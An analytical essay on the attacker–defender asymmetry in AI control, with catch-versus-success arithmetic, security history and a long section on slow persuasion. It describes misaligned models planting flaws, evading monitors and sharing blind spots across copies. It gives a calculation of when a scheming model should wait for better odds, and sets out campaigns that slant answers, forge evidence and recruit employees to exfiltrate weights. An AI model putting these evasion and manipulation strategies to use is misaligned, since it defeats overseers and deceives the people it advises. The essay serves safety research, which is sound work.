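# One success or one catch: the attacker–defender asymmetry in AI control, and whether it holds for slow persuasion

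## Two opposite claims about who needs to succeed only once

AI control is an approach to AI safety that tries to make sure an AI system could not take over the world even if it were trying to. Much of the work on catastrophic risk from AI aims instead at alignment, which means making sure that AI systems don't want to cause harm. AXRP's *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), a podcast interview with two researchers in the field, draws this contrast.

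According to one argument in AI control, a system that keeps attempting harm has to escape detection every time, while the people watching it need to detect it only once. If so, a long contest favours the people watching. This reverses a much better-known argument, in which the attacker needs to succeed only once and the defender every time.

Suppose a company uses an AI model to write part of the software that guards its servers. The model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It writes a login routine with a small flaw that would let it in later. Writing the flaw is an attempt, which is an act or short chain of acts by which the model tries to gain something its overseers would refuse. An overseer is anyone who watches the model's conduct and can act on what they find. Here the overseers are the company's engineers, but an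 overseer can also be the model's developer, a platform or a state.

The attempt can end in several ways. It succeeds if the flaw goes into service and the model uses it. It ends in a catch if an engineer finds the flaw together with strong evidence that the model put it there on purpose. It ends in a silent failure if a colleague rewrites the routine for some unrelated reason and removes the flaw without anyone ever learning that it existed. After a silent failure, the model has neither gained nor lost anything, and it can try again next week. Sabotage of this kind is discrete, since it consists of a few acts, each of which is incriminating once somebody understands it.

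Suppose the same model advises an official who is deciding how much authority her department should hand over to automated systems. She asks it four hundred questions in a year, and every answer is accurate. But the model describes the case for automation slightly more favorably than a neutral adviser would, and it occasionally leaves out a study that weakens that case. This is a slant, meaning a consistent lean toward one conclusion, measured against a stated baseline. A diffuse campaign is influence that a model builds from many small acts, each with an innocent explanation.

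### The attacker needs one success

On 12 October 1984 a bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for the Conservative Party conference. The Provisional IRA, a paramilitary organisation fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, meant to kill Thatcher and her cabinet. Patrick Magee, one of its members, had hidden the bomb in the hotel a month earlier with a long-delay timer. It killed five people and injured thirty-four others, but Thatcher and her husband narrowly escaped, as McIntyre (2024) recounts in *The Iron Lady and the IRA*. The IRA claimed responsibility later that day. It said in a statement that it had been unlucky, but "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always". The wording varies slightly between printings, but McIntyre and the republican newspaper Phoblacht, in *On This Day, 1984*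 (2016), agree on this sentence.

This reasoning assumes that success is final, because nobody can undo the killing of a prime minister, and that failure does the organisation little harm, because it can try again. Years later, The Irish Times' *Heavily infiltrated `Real IRA' needs to `get lucky' only once* applied the same reasoning to a dissident group that seemed intent on continuing its attacks until, on the balance of probabilities, one of them worked. The article also reports that so many of those attacks had failed because police and military intelligence had heavily infiltrated the group.

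The failure at Brighton also had consequences for the IRA. Detectives worked out how long the timer had run, counted back to the day it was set, and found a guest in the hotel register under the name "Roy Walsh". Scotland Yard then matched a print on the registration card to one it held for Magee, according to The Guardian's *Strange case of 'Roy Walsh', the bomber who tried to kill Thatcher*. In June 1985 police raided a flat in Glasgow and arrested him with four other IRA members. The Christian Science Monitor's *Combating terrorism/Turning world against terrorists. Britain gains on IRA terror* reported at the time that they also found a list of twelve seaside resorts where the group planned to plant bombs that summer, and the name of a London hotel where a bomb was already in place. The Press' *Bomb plotters convicted* (1986) reported the convictions. The evidence from one attack therefore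 helped to stop a series of others, though probably not alone, since The Christian Science Monitor credits some of the police breakthroughs of the period to tip-offs from IRA members. The IRA also survived the loss of these five people.

The slogan caught on even though the plot failed. In *"One Single" vs "Every Single"*, Charles Cameron traces a commonplace of counterterrorism to the IRA's press release. That is one blogger's account, and it is harder to establish whether computer security borrowed the idea from the same source.

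An IRA man does appear in an early computing version, though. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson imagined Paddy, who works for the IRA and wants a list of informers from a British Army computer, and Brian, whose job is to stop him. The software has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy has 1,000 hours a year for testing and finds about one bug. Brian has 10 million hours. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 bugs in that year, with a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them. This seems to be a slip, since Anderson's inputs give about 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes his point stronger. Brian has ten thousand times Paddy's resources and still probably loses, because Paddy can use any bug while Brian has to find the one Paddy found.

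Anderson considers some solutions, such as making the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely, but expects commercial pressure to hinder them. In his model, the contest ends once Paddy has a bug that Brian has missed, and Brian has no chance to notice Paddy at work.

The name "the defender's dilemma" came into use at about the same time. It appears in a heading in *Writing Secure Code*, a Microsoft Press manual for programmers published in December 2002. O'Reilly's table of contents for the book lists the principles under that heading: the defender has to cover every point, prepare for attacks nobody has seen yet, stay alert all the time and keep to the rules, while the attacker has none of these burdens. In LinuxSecurity's *An Interview with Gary McGraw, Co-author of Exploiting Software*, McGraw says that attackers need to find one flaw, while defenders have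 to find and remove them all. *The Defender's Dilemma*, a study by Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) for the American research organisation RAND, drew on interviews with 18 chief information security officers and concluded that such officers feel that attackers have the upper hand and will keep it. This is evidence of how defenders see their position, not necessarily of who wins.

### The intruder has to avoid every mistake

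In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), the security specialist Richard Bejtlich reversed the claim. He granted that an intruder who gets into one machine can usually go on to compromise the whole organisation. But the defender needs to spot only a single indicator of the break-in to start responding. Bejtlich called this the intruder's dilemma. An indicator is any trace the intruder leaves, such as a login at an odd hour or a program that nobody installed. Even one machine offers many indicators, and the chance of discovery rises as the intruder spreads to more machines.

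Bejtlich added the condition that defenders can detect only what they can see. Security teams often lack that visibility because other people own the computers. His dilemma is therefore partly an argument for giving security teams better access, and it doesn't show that intruders generally get caught.

Others have since made the same point. In *The worst truism in information security*, Alex Gaynor argues that monitoring forces attackers to be perfect, because one mistake can alert the defenders. He says defenders are winning when breaking in undetected costs more than the contents are worth. He also warns that defenders who overestimate their ability to detect intrusions give the advantage back to attackers. In a talk called *Five Lies and a Truth*, David Bianco identifies the error in the older slogan more exactly. The defender's dilemma considers only a small part of an attack, the initial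 point of entry. In his slides, which Picus Security hosts, he reverses the slogan, so that attackers have to get the entire attack right and defenders need only one detection.

Bianco's diagnosis explains how both claims can be true. The defender has to block every way in to keep an intruder out, but an intruder who gets in has to avoid detection at every further step. Which side has the harder task depends on how much the attacker still has to do between getting in and doing the damage, and on how much of it the defender can see. Once Magee had planted his bomb, he only had to wait, and detection after the explosion came too late for the people in the hotel. Someone stealing company records has to find them, collect them and send them out, and the defender may be able to see any of these steps.

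### The version for AI models

AI safety researchers inherited the older claim. If a powerful model could do something irreversible, a single failure of safety measures at a bad moment may be impossible to undo. People worried about this sometimes speak of a "first critical try", the first occasion on which failure would be unrecoverable and nobody could learn from it.

*Catching AIs red-handed*, a post by the AI control organisation Redwood Research, applies the phrase to both sides. It discusses models that deliberately try to defeat safety measures, and uses "escaping" as shorthand for a model copying itself out of its developer's control, hacking the data centre it runs in, or causing some other bad outcome that is hard to reverse. Redwood Research argues that an escape attempt is dangerous for the model too. If the attempt fails and the developer catches it, the developer's suspicion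 is confirmed, and it may stop using the model or use the example to make the next attempt harder. Even a few catches reduce the model's chances, so it also has strong reason to get things right the first time.

This is close to Bejtlich's dilemma, but the consequences of detection extend further. An intruder detected by a company loses that intrusion and can start again elsewhere, whereas a model caught by its developer has revealed something about itself that bears on everything the developer lets it do afterwards.

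Researchers who test a set of safeguards should count a catch as a win and check that a scheming model will not cause a catastrophe before somebody catches it. This holds if the model never causes a catastrophe or if its overseers catch it first. Silent failures fall under the first case. Redwood Research would much rather have a catch, because a silent failure prevents the harm only for the time being and the overseers learn nothing from it. Such failures can happen quite easily. An attempt that needs several copies of the model may fail when one copy doesn't carry on, or a safeguard may block an act without prompting anybody to look into it. The "once" in "the overseers need to catch it only once" therefore refers to catches, and silent failures don't count towards it, however many there are.

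The argument depends on several assumptions, the first of which is that attempts are separate events. An overseer can count planted flaws and say when each began and how it ended, and the model risks being caught each time it plants another. Redwood Research is mostly concerned with outcomes of this sort, which might take only a few actions.

A catch also has to be recognisable as one. If the overseers find the flaw but attribute it to carelessness, nothing changes. Redwood Research wants overseers to be extremely confident before they call something a catch. It thinks developers can probably set things up so that a model can't escape without doing something clearly intentional, though people might still fail to notice or understand it.

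The catch also has to implicate every copy of the model. Here the overseers have an advantage over the police in the Brighton case. Magee's arrest gave the police evidence about him and his associates, but other IRA members had their own fingerprints and plans. Copies of one model share the same trained parameters, so misconduct by one is evidence about all of them. In Redwood Research's representative case, one copy writes a flaw into security-critical software, another reviews the code and avoids the tests that would expose the flaw, and another tries to exploit it. Once the overseers have found one of these acts, finding the others is probably easy. The evidence is weaker if the overseers catch a similar model rather than the one they deployed.

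Finally, the overseers have to respond. Redwood Research calls it plausible that developers would stop using a model after catching it, but its later piece *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* also considers developers who knowingly keep using it.

All four premises look reasonable for planted code, at least as a starting point, but Redwood Research does not claim to have argued for them more widely. An appendix to *Catching AIs red-handed* mentions other dangers from scheming models, including "subtly gaining influence over time", and sets them aside for that post, adding that similar strategies can probably handle them. Its brief, hedged argument is that when a model does harm through many actions with small effects, it is less clear that any single action would be unmistakably deliberate, but it will probably still be possible in principle to tell that the actions taken together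 were not accidental.

Persuasion is an obvious case of influence gained in this way, but whether the asymmetry applies to it is an open question. The official's adviser has given her four hundred answers. It may have risked exposure with each one, as it would have by planting four hundred flaws, or it may risk exposure only when somebody compares the answers. If somebody did compare them and found a slant, it is also unclear whether that would count as a catch. Bejtlich expected a bigger intrusion to be easier to notice. A campaign that reaches a million people is bigger than one that reaches a single official, but each person sees only their own conversation.

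## The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Overseers may need only one catch, but the model needs only one success, and which comes first depends on how likely each is. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, is caught with probability c, and otherwise fails undetected, with probability 1 − s − c. Suppose also that attempts are independent, that these probabilities stay the same, and that the first success or catch ends the contest.

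The model succeeds on its first attempt with probability s. To succeed on its second it has to fail silently first, so the chance of that is (1 − s − c) × s. For the third it is (1 − s − c)^2 × s, and so on. Adding up n of these terms gives the chance that the model succeeds within n attempts, before any catch:

s/(s + c) × [1 − (1 − s − c)^n]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the contest has ended, in a success or a catch, by the nth attempt. The fraction in front is the share of those endings that the model wins. As n grows, the bracketed part approaches 1, so the result approaches the fraction, which depends only on the ratio of s to c.

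Silent failures therefore don't affect the chance that the attacker succeeds before being caught. The same is true in the dice game craps, where a player may have to roll a 4 before rolling a 7. Of the 36 ways two dice can land, three make 4 and six make 7. The other 27 lead to another roll, so the player wins one time in three.

A model's chance of succeeding before it is caught depends on how its success rate compares with the rate at which overseers catch it. If 0.5% of its attempts succeed and overseers catch 5%, the model eventually wins about 9% of the time. If they catch 0.5%, it wins half the time, and if they catch 0.05%, it wins 91% of the time. Overseers can therefore miss nineteen attempts out of twenty and still be likely to stop the model, while a model can be likely to win even though more than 99% of its attempts fail.

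The long run can take a while to arrive, though. This is the model's chance of success, with s fixed at 0.5%:

| Chance of a catch per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 | Within 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 31.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 38.5% | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| None | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% | 100% |

Over ten attempts, overseers who catch one attempt in twenty are little safer than overseers who catch none. Catching attempts protects them mainly when the contest is long.

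### When a catch doesn't end the contest

Redwood Research works through a case with a much higher catch rate, in which overseers catch 99% of attempts and the other 1% succeed. No attempt fails unnoticed, so if the first catch ends the contest, the model gets only one attempt and has a 1% chance of success.

Now suppose the overseers stop each attempt they catch but keep using the model exactly as before. Over 100 attempts, the model's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With the same monitoring, the risk is 1% or 63% depending on how the overseers respond to a catch.

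Between these two, Redwood Research imagines that each catch halves the model's chance on later attempts, perhaps because the overseers learn what to look for. The chances then run 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, adding up to about 2% however many attempts the model makes. The halving is an illustrative assumption, and whether real catches reduce later risk that much is an empirical question. If each catch cut the later chance by a tenth instead of a half, the total would be about 9.5%. If it cut the chance by only a hundredth, the total would be 63% again, this time over an unlimited number of attempts.

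Overseers might also let several catches go by before they act. If they act only on the mth catch, the model's long-run chance of winning is 1 − [c/(s + c)]^m, because the overseers need m catches before the model's first success. The earlier model, which succeeds 0.5% of the time and is caught 5% of the time, wins 9% of contests if the overseers act on the first catch and 17% if they act on the second. If they explain away nine catches as glitches and act on the tenth, it wins 61%, even though each attempt is ten times as likely to be caught as to succeed. If they wait for the thirtieth, it wins 94%.

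### Many tries or one long chain

So far, each attempt has counted as a single event. Bianco's criticism of the defender's dilemma, that an attack continues well past the point of entry, applies here too. In his 2021 slides, he extends it even to flaws known only to the attacker, which look like the hardest case for a defender. Exploiting such a flaw only gives the attacker a foothold, and he thinks defenders should concentrate on what the attacker does next.

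If an attack takes k steps and the defender detects each one with probability d, the whole attack goes undetected with probability (1 − d)^k, so extra steps help the defender. At 10% detection per step, an attacker gets through one step undetected 90% of the time, five steps 59% of the time and twenty steps 12% of the time. Separate tries help the attacker, because if each try succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^n, which rises with n.

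In *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage*, the security specialist Zeltser also treats an attack as a chain and says the defender needs to interfere with just one step to foil it, after which the attacker has to adjust tactics. That is true, but the attacker can still try again, and interfering with a step may produce only a silent failure.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) combines tries and steps in one formula and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than Bianco. It describes a break-in as an "OR-of-ANDs": the attacker needs only one path to work, but must get past every defence on that path. Suppose each defence fails 10% of the time. A path with three defences then works 0.1% of the time, but with 100 such paths the chance that at least one works is 9.5%. The Cloud Security Alliance stresses that these numbers are illustrative, and nobody measured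 them.

The attacker also picks the path most likely to succeed. In another of the paper's examples, a direct attack on a company's database has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, while tricking a developer into giving away access has a 0.045% chance, so the attacker targets the developer. The relevant s is therefore the highest one available to the attacker, which averaging over all the paths would hide.

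The 9.5% is the chance that at least one path works, but the attacker has that chance of succeeding only if he can try all 100 and continue after every failure. If each path also carries a 10% chance of a catch that stops him for good, his chance of success falls to about 1%. With a 1% chance of a catch, it is about 6%. The dispute over which side has the structural advantage is largely about how likely each attempt is to end in such a catch.

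The earlier formula can account for both steps and catches. Suppose an attempt takes k steps, detecting any step counts as a catch, and an undetected attempt succeeds with probability q. Then s = q(1 − d)^k and c = 1 − (1 − d)^k. With d at 10% and q at 50%, a model whose attempts take one step wins 82% of contests in the long run, while a model whose attempts take ten steps wins 21%. The difference matters for planted code, which usually takes several steps.

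Bianco has since become more worried about attackers. In *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, Bianco still thinks the chain favours defenders against criminals who use AI agents, partly because a tool is permanently useless once defenders have identified it. But an agent can run through the chain in minutes, so a human analyst who reads an alarm the next morning may be too late to prevent the damage. The attempt then counts as a success rather than a catch, so the same alarms produce a smaller c.

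He also writes that an attacker can succeed with AI that fails 95% of the time, since another try costs almost nothing. At a 5% success rate, 59 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success if every failure goes undetected. But if another 5% of tries get the attacker caught and stopped for good, the attacker succeeds only half the time. Cheap computing makes more tries affordable but doesn't reduce the consequences of being caught.

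The adviser with four hundred slanted answers fits neither pattern well. Persuasion may have no single moment of success, so the model's answers aren't four hundred tries at one prize. They look more like a long chain in which every answer has to pass without arousing suspicion, and on that reading a longer campaign should make the model more likely to be caught. If the official had a 1% chance of detecting the slant in each answer, all four hundred would pass unseen only 2% of the time. At 0.01%, they would do so 96% of the time. If an accurate, mildly favourable answer contains nothing to detect, d is zero and a chain of any length goes unseen. Each additional machine adds some chance of discovery in the intrusions Bejtlich described, but it isn't clear that each additional answer does.

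### Attempts that share a blind spot

These formulas all multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the attempts are independent. Suppose the model makes 50 attempts and overseers catch 10% on average. If the attempts are independent, the probability that none is caught is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the overseers can recognise this kind of act, and that they catch every instance if they can and none if they can't. The average catch rate is still 10%, and the expected number of catches is still five. But there is now a 90% chance that all 50 attempts escape, because repeating an act doesn't help overseers who can't recognise it.

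Most real situations probably lie between these extremes. If the catch rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%, depending on what kind of act the model has chosen, the average is again 10%, but the chance that all 50 attempts escape is 9.8%, about nineteen times the figure for independent attempts. Doubling the number of attempts to 100 lowers that chance only to about 5%, whereas with a fixed 10% catch rate it would be close to zero.

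Some data from a different subject support the mathematics of mixed chances. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated tries by AI systems at 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to make models comply with 159 harmful requests they should refuse. For any one problem or request, the results matched independent tries with probability p of success, so the chance of at least one success in k tries was 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average success rate across all of them rose much more slowly, because a few had such a small p that success took a very large number of tries, and these cases came to dominate the average as k grew.

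One small model was an exception. Its average rose much faster because it complied with every request within the allowed number of tries. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that the slow rise, which follows a power law, appears only if enough cases have a p close to zero. Overseers who measure an average catch rate of 10% therefore can't calculate the chance that fifty acts all go uncaught by raising 0.9 to the fiftieth power, unless every kind of act is about equally visible to them.

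Published tests of prompt injection show a similar shortfall. In these attacks an outsider hides instructions in text that a model reads, so the attacker is a person and the model is the target. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. For its successor Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without safeguards, VentureBeat reports 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, when independent attempts would have given practically 100%. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack failed in all 200 attempts.

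The gap between measured success rates and those expected from independent attempts is smaller in the newest figures, which cover fewer attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives success rates against Opus 5 of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen, compared with roughly 3% under independence. For Opus 4.8, the rates are 0.5% and 5.5%, compared with about 7%. A mixture of easy and hard targets would produce this pattern, though the totals alone aren't enough to show that it did.

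In these tests, the dependence between attempts helps the defender, because the attacker is the one relying on repetition. It can hinder a misaligned model in the same way. If a safeguard completely blocks one kind of sabotage, repeating the attempt won't help. Dependence hurts whichever side needs at least one success out of many chances, including overseers who count on catching the model eventually.

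Redwood Research makes a similar allowance in one of its hypothetical cases. People playing a misaligned model escape in 0.5% of tests, but the developer puts the real chance of an escape before the first catch at 5% because it has doubts about the tests. The arithmetic seems right to me.

 A weakness in the tests is a blind spot too, and it would affect every attempt at once.

Persuasion seems especially exposed to this. An official who already leans towards automation will overlook the four-hundredth answer that favours it for the same reason she overlooked the first, so four hundred answers may give her closer to one chance of noticing than four hundred.

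### Copies that share their weights

Copies of one model share the same trained parameters, or weights, so their conduct is correlated as well. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research explained the drawback by comparing models with employees. Probably less than 1% of Google's staff are spies, so an employee who reviews a colleague's sensitive proposal is very likely honest. With copies of a model, probably either all of them are scheming against the company or none are. Having a second copy check the first may therefore add a step to the chain at which the chance of detection is close to zero.

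The same correlation helps the overseers once they catch something. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* predicts that a single catch will help far more against a scheming model than against spies. Suppose twenty unconnected spies each make one attempt, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being caught. On average the company catches one spy, and the other nineteen keep their jobs. If twenty copies of a model do the same, there is a 64% chance of at least one catch, and that catch is evidence against all twenty. The company can also run follow-up experiments on the model, and the incident is harder to explain away.

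The arithmetic therefore counts all the copies' attempts together, because an attempt by any copy puts the rest at risk. This gives the overseers an advantage, but only once they catch a copy. Until then, a blind spot that hides one copy's conduct will tend to hide the conduct of all of them.

### Why a patient model may make few attempts

A model that attempts harm constantly is likely to reveal itself early. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical model that makes 1,000 attempts over its whole deployment and can't tell early tasks from late ones. The overseers examine everything it does in the first 0.25% of the deployment. Each attempt has a 0.25% chance of falling in that period, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9975^1000, or 92%.

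That is the chance that overseers examine at least one attempt, and even careful overseers might not recognise it. If they recognised half the attempts they examined, their chance of a catch would be about 71%. The figure also depends on the model being unable to tell how far along the deployment is. Redwood Research doesn't assume this, because the tasks people give a model will probably change over time.

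The result depends most on the assumption of 1,000 attempts. With 100 attempts, the chance that at least one falls in the early period is 22%, and with ten it is 2.5%. A model that behaves badly only in rare circumstances may never do so while anyone is looking closely.

The earlier formula shows when a model should wait. Let V be its chance of eventually succeeding if it passes up the current opportunity. If it acts now, it succeeds with probability s, is caught and loses any further chance with probability c, and otherwise still has chance V. Its total chance is s + (1 − s − c)V, which is greater than V only if s/(s + c) is greater than V. A model with a 30% chance of succeeding later should therefore pass up an opportunity with a 0.5% chance of success and a 5% chance of being caught, because s/(s + c) is only about 9%. It should take an opportunity where both chances are 5%, because the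 ratio is then 50%.

The threat of being caught still helps the overseers here, because it deters poor attempts. But it also makes the catch rate on ordinary attempts a weak guide to the rare ones that a patient model would actually make. Waiting is risky for the model too. Its developer may replace it or improve the safeguards, and either would lower V and make worse opportunities worth taking. The model may also misjudge its opportunities. Zeltser quotes Bianco's remark that attackers usually work with imperfect knowledge of their surroundings.

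A few harmful actions are easy to miss among many harmless ones. Overseers who review a random 1% of a model's actions have about a 3% chance of reviewing a harmful one if there are only three, but will almost certainly review at least one if there are a thousand. *What's worse, spies or schemers?* notes that a model could use its many actions either to hide a few catastrophic ones or to spread small, subtle failures among them.

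A saboteur can choose between these, but a persuader mostly can't, because one slanted answer is unlikely to change how a department is run. A model has to keep slanting its answers to sway the official, so reviewers who sample them will often see slanted ones. But they can read a slanted answer without noticing the slant. In the formula's terms, the persuader gives up rarity for a very small c per act. Whether that is a good trade depends on s, which is hard to define when no single answer is enough to succeed.

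## What counts as success in a persuasion campaign

Whether a persuader needs only one success depends on what it is trying to gain. A misaligned model might want one particular person to do something for it, such as an engineer who can switch off a safeguard, and then one success is enough. It might want a handful of officials to decide a series of questions its way, in which case one success is sometimes enough. Or it might want millions of people to change their minds about how much control AI systems should have. One success is hardly ever enough for that, because changing one voter's mind achieves almost nothing.

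### Recruiting one well-placed person

Suppose a model tries to persuade employees of its developer to copy its weights to an outside server. Each employee it approaches may agree, report the approach, or take it for a malfunction and forget about it. These outcomes correspond to the success, the catch and the silent failure of the planted login routine, so the formula for repeated attempts applies. If one employee in a thousand would agree and one in twenty would report it, the model has about a 2% chance of getting its copy before anyone reports it. One recruit who goes through with it is enough, because nobody can take the weights back once they are outside.

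Overseers can learn of a persuasion attempt from any employee who refuses, whereas they can find a flaw planted in code only when somebody reads it. A careful model would therefore win people over slowly and make its request only to somebody very likely to agree. Its campaign would be diffuse until the last step, when it has to ask for something the employee plainly shouldn't do.

It is hard to say how likely this is to work, because experiments on persuasion measure how far people move on average, while a recruiter needs only the most receptive person it can reach. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, suggests that evolution probably favoured people whom others couldn't easily manipulate, so a short conversation with an untrusted party shouldn't often change what somebody does on important matters. But the essay also points to delusions as evidence that people can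 hold a belief very firmly against overwhelming evidence. A recruiter would have to produce conviction in one chosen belief, which the essay says seems much harder than producing one of these "natural" delusions.

### Steering a few decision-makers

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a LessWrong post, describes a busy politician whose AI assistant wants to turn him against his longtime adviser. The assistant tells him outright that the adviser is secretly undermining him. Over the next month, the claim gathers support. His chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work lately. An AI fabricates a think-tank report that the adviser's foreign policy suggestions have gone badly. Constituents send angry emails, some real and some synthetic, about an issue the adviser told him to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence against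 the claim, the assistant shows him the weakest counterarguments available.

He also has good reason to trust it. He once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and his state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs.

One objection is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for any of this to happen. The author replies that adoption is well under way. In January 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the AI model Grok would join Google's on the Pentagon's network, and a senior US general said that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately". These examples are evidence that officials use AI, but not that they let it settle questions of trust among their own staff.

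The author answers another objection, that people resist beliefs they have reason not to hold, by arguing that most of the incentives will favour belief. The assistant has usually been right, colleagues rely on it too, and it can present almost any request as good for the politician's constituents and his re-election. The author grants that people who actively check claims are the hardest for an AI to exploit, but expects most officials not to do this. This reasoning about motives is plausible, but the post doesn't test it.

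The last objection is that a person harmed by the lie, or a rival AI, will expose it. The author replies that the assistant filters what the politician reads, so a correction may never reach him, or may look like one argument against many. A rival AI would need both a motive and an opportunity to expose the lie. The author mentions tobacco executives, who long maintained that smoking was safe, as a historical parallel. This is weak evidence about false beliefs, because the executives had money at stake and may not have believed what they were saying.

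Only the reports of adoption are more than conjecture, and the author is open about most of the assumptions. The author assumes an AI that outperforms humans at every remote job, makes AI research a hundred times faster, and tries hard to convince people of particular falsehoods. The author also assumes that different models collude, that training can't easily correct them, and that nobody has put safeguards in place. The sources that seem to confirm a claim all trace back to one AI, so its copies have to coordinate, which the author concedes is harder without a shared memory.

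The story also mixes two kinds of conduct. The forged report and the synthetic emails are discrete sabotage, and a staff member who checked the report's figures might expose it. Showing the politician only weak counterarguments is biased selection. The author suspects that persuasion often needs no explicit lies, only a choice of which evidence to highlight, but doesn't argue for this at length. A model that only selected evidence would be much harder to catch, but it would probably also have less effect, since much of the persuasion in the story relies on the forgeries.

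A commenter doubts that any of this goes far beyond what human experts already do. Technical advisers often exaggerate the threats their field studies, or have political biases, and they influence decisions, but democracies have survived them. The author answers that an AI would be both adviser and executive assistant, would stand between the politician and much of his information, and could reach many decision-makers. The commenter accepts that people would be tempted to defer to such a capable AI on every question of strategy, but thinks "persuasion" is the wrong word for it. If the commenter is right, the campaign succeeds when the politician stops checking the AI's advice, and that moment can't be tied to any particular decision.

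*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* ends with a version of the attacker's slogan: the AI "only needs to succeed occasionally on specific decisions", while humans may need constant vigilance. But occasional success may fall well short of what the AI needs. In the comments, the author says these decisions may be catastrophic only in combination, although a very small set of important ones could also be enough.

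A campaign's chance of success depends heavily on how many decisions it must sway. If a model tries to sway twenty decisions and has an independent 30% chance with each, it will almost certainly sway at least one. It has a 76% chance of swaying at least five, but only a 5% chance of swaying at least ten. Many decisions can also be reversed. For example, a politician who fired an adviser because of a false claim can rehire the adviser after learning the truth.

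But the decisions may not be independent. If the adviser was the person most likely to question the assistant, removing him makes each later decision easier to sway and the slant less likely to be noticed. Such an early success is worth much more than one success in twenty, so the attacker's slogan partly fits.

### What experiments find about changing many minds

Researchers have much better evidence about ordinary members of the public, whom they can recruit by the thousand. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

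The most persuasive ordinary model, a version of GPT-4o, shifted people's views 11.8 points more than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 8.3 points when models were simply told to be persuasive and 10.6 when they were told to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring the arguments to personal information added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

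*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports experiments in which participants talked with a model that advocated one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential, 2025 Canadian federal or 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than video adverts typically do. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear whether the effects would carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

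Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled people. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions in a text chat, typically for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the tournament group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 ordinary people who competed at persuading others. The average shifts, compared with people who chatted about a neutral topic, were as follows:

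| Persuader | Shift right after the conversation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI systems | about 12.9 points |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group. The AI systems seem to have done better because they wrote so much more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. An AI limited to human length and speed made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than coached debaters.

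A further experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. Participants gave up real money, but that is a much smaller step than betraying an employer or giving up control of a department.

### What the experiments leave out

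A campaign has to get people's attention before it can persuade them, but the experiments used paid participants. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that conversations this long are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. A misaligned model inside a popular assistant would already have much of its audience, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

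Somebody who asks for help with a letter hasn't asked for 37 claims about immigration, and a model that supplied them would be easy to notice. The official's four hundred answers are slanted more quietly, so they lack the large number of claims that seems to explain most of the AI advantage. The effects of open advocacy are therefore more likely to overstate than understate what one slanted answer can do.

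The experiments also left out opponents, since the control conversations were neutral and nobody argued the other side afterwards. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) expects everyone involved in elections and referendums to use these tools soon, which would make access to them broadly equal. Rival campaigns would then cancel out some of each other's effect, but not necessarily a misaligned model's influence. If both campaigns used the same model, it could argue slightly better for one of them. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly worry that the companies supplying such systems could decide which positions their models will argue for.

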